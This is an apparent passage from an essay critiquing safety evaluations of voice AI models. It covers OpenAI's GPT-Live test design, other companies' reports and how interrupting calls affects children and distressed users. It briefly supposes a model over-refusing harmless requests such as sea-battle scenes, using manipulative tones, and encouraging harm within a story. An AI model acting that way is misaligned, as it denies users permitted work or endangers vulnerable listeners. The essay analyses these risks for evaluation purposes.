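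OpenAI's choice of prompts also favours the new models. It built the real set around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not handled ideally, and aimed the synthetic set at areas where it expected its existing models to be weak. Suppose two equally safe models each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts, 50 of them the same. If a test uses only the 100 prompts that the old model failed, the old model scores 0 and the new one scores 0.5. OpenAI's selection can't have been that strict, since the old models scored as high as 0.97, but it biases the comparison in the same direction.

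This makes the result for emotional reliance more interesting. GPT-Live-1's score on real prompts fell from 0.88 to 0.82 even though the choice of prompts should have helped it. OpenAI notes that the fall is not statistically significant. It doesn't give the number of prompts, but a simple comparison at the usual 5 per cent level would have found a difference of this size significant with more than about 270:

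(1.96 / 0.06)² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) ≈ 270

The set was therefore probably smaller than that. With 100 prompts, for example, the result would be compatible with anything from a 16-point fall to a 4-point rise. So "not significant" here means that the test was too small to show whether performance had changed, and GPT-Live-1 may well have been worse than its predecessor.

On synthetic prompts, the score for emotional reliance rose from 0.72 to 0.91. This can be consistent with the fall on real prompts because the two sets differ. In a synthetic prompt, a user might declare that they need nobody but the model, which is easy to recognise from a policy. OpenAI explains that the real prompts often have longer histories, more ambiguous content and users who persist, and that failures on them can be subtler and less severe. The real prompts are closer to the case of a player who, after an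 hour with the captain, asks him to stay a little longer. For a character that people return to, the fall on real prompts is probably the better guide, though it is less certain. Neither set can show whether a user becomes dependent over several weeks.

OpenAI does not say whether anyone graded the tone of the replies. For GPT-4o, it scored only the text of the output unless a test concerned the voice. If it did the same for GPT-Live, a sensibly worded reply in a pleading voice would have passed. The tests may also have left out the user's tone. OpenAI writes that it transcribed the real recordings and then generated the model's response, but it is unclear whether the model received the audio or only the transcript.

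The tests also leave out harmless requests. OpenAI published a score for how well GPT-4o avoids unnecessary refusals, 0.91 in audio, but the *GPT-Live System Card* has no such score. The rise from 0.61 to 0.97 for gore could therefore partly reflect a model that refuses harmless requests, such as sea battle scenes, more often.

### What other companies have published

OpenAI has published more about this than its competitors. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) lists the kinds of content Google's voice model must not produce and the kinds of test it went through, but gives no safety scores. For safeguards, it refers readers to the document for Gemini 3 Pro, on which the voice model is based.

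Amazon's 2025 report on Nova Sonic, a speech-to-speech model, describes moderating both the user's input and the model's output. Unlike OpenAI, Amazon says it assessed whether the rhythm and tone of replies were appropriate, and its testers looked for tones of voice that could manipulate people. Amazon also restricts the model to speech, with no music or sound effects. This avoids much of the problem with non-verbal sounds, but it also means the model can't add effects such as cannon fire to a pirate story. The report has no safety scores, so readers can't tell how well these measures work.

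xAI does not appear to have published a safety report on its voice models. The safety areas that xAI lists for Grok 4.6 include mental health and resistance to manipulation by users, but not voice. For Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, xAI (2026) published a summary of the training data, which is a different kind of document.

### Ending a call in the middle of a story

Ending the call is the surest way to stop a model that is saying something dangerous. It also cuts off the only voice the user is hearing, sometimes at the worst moment. OpenAI has published nothing on how users react to this, so the likely effects have to be worked out by reasoning through particular cases.

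Suppose Maya, the child listening to Fennel's story, says something that triggers a check, and the badger goes silent mid-sentence. She can't tell whether a safety measure stopped him or the battery ran out. She may decide that Fennel is angry with her, or that something bad has happened to the boat. If she had just told him that somebody was hurting her, she might also learn not to mention it again.

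An adult in despair could take the silence as one more person hanging up, and may never look at the helpline number on the screen. It would usually be better for the model to stop the story and keep talking. It could ask whether the person is in danger now, and stay on the line while they contact someone. But if the model itself is making things worse, for example by agreeing that the deckhand should go over the side, the system should cut off that reply at once, and another voice can take over.

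A fixed spoken message suits this well. People can write and check it in advance, so it needs no filter, and a voice clearly different from the captain's would show that it isn't part of the story. For a child, the message might be: "The story has to stop now. You haven't done anything wrong. Please go and find a grown-up." This takes about eight seconds to say. The app could then alert the parent, unless the child has said that the parent is the danger.

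False alarms are another reason to try milder steps first. Suppose 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check catches 95 per cent of those calls but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 calls, it would flag 95 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so ending every flagged call would be a mistake about nine times in ten. If the system only steers the reply, users in most of the harmless calls lose a line or two of the story.

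### Measuring whether an intervention helps

It would be more useful for a company to report how many words of unsafe speech users heard before it stopped than how many times its safeguards intervened. The number of interventions would include false alarms and messages that nobody listened to. The slowest cases matter more than the average, since a check that usually takes one second and occasionally takes ten will sometimes let 25 words through.

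The content of an interruption matters as well. *DuplexAct* (2026), a benchmark for full-duplex models, includes situations where a user describes doing something dangerous and the model should interrupt. An automatic judge decides whether the interruption addressed the danger or only announced that the model was interrupting. "Wait, hold on!" would fail, while "Unplug the toaster before you put a knife in it" would pass. If the evidence is ambiguous, the judge must fail the interruption. Researchers could apply the same test to a safety message that interrupts the captain, although this judge assesses only the words and would miss an alarming tone.

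To count false alarms, testers would need long, legitimate stories with murders, storms and frightened characters, told with the safeguards switched on. The stories should include the shouting and sound effects that real players add. Adding a few unsafe turns to the same stories would show how much the safeguards miss. Running both versions once with audio and once with only a transcript would show how much accuracy the safeguards lose without the sound.

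Users' behaviour afterwards is harder to measure and more important. Researchers would need to find out whether, after a message about self-harm, the person contacted a helpline or someone they know, and whether they called back within a minute and put the same request to a different character. Follow-up interviews could show whether users understood why the story had stopped. For children, researchers could use a harmless interruption, such as a lost connection, and then ask what the child thought had happened to Fennel.

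Users who received a safety message were probably already in more trouble than those who didn't, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. For low-risk cases, a company could choose at random between steering the reply and playing a message, then compare the outcomes. Withholding help at random from someone in danger would be wrong, but a trial could compare two reasonable ways of giving it, such as ending the call after the helpline message or keeping the line open.
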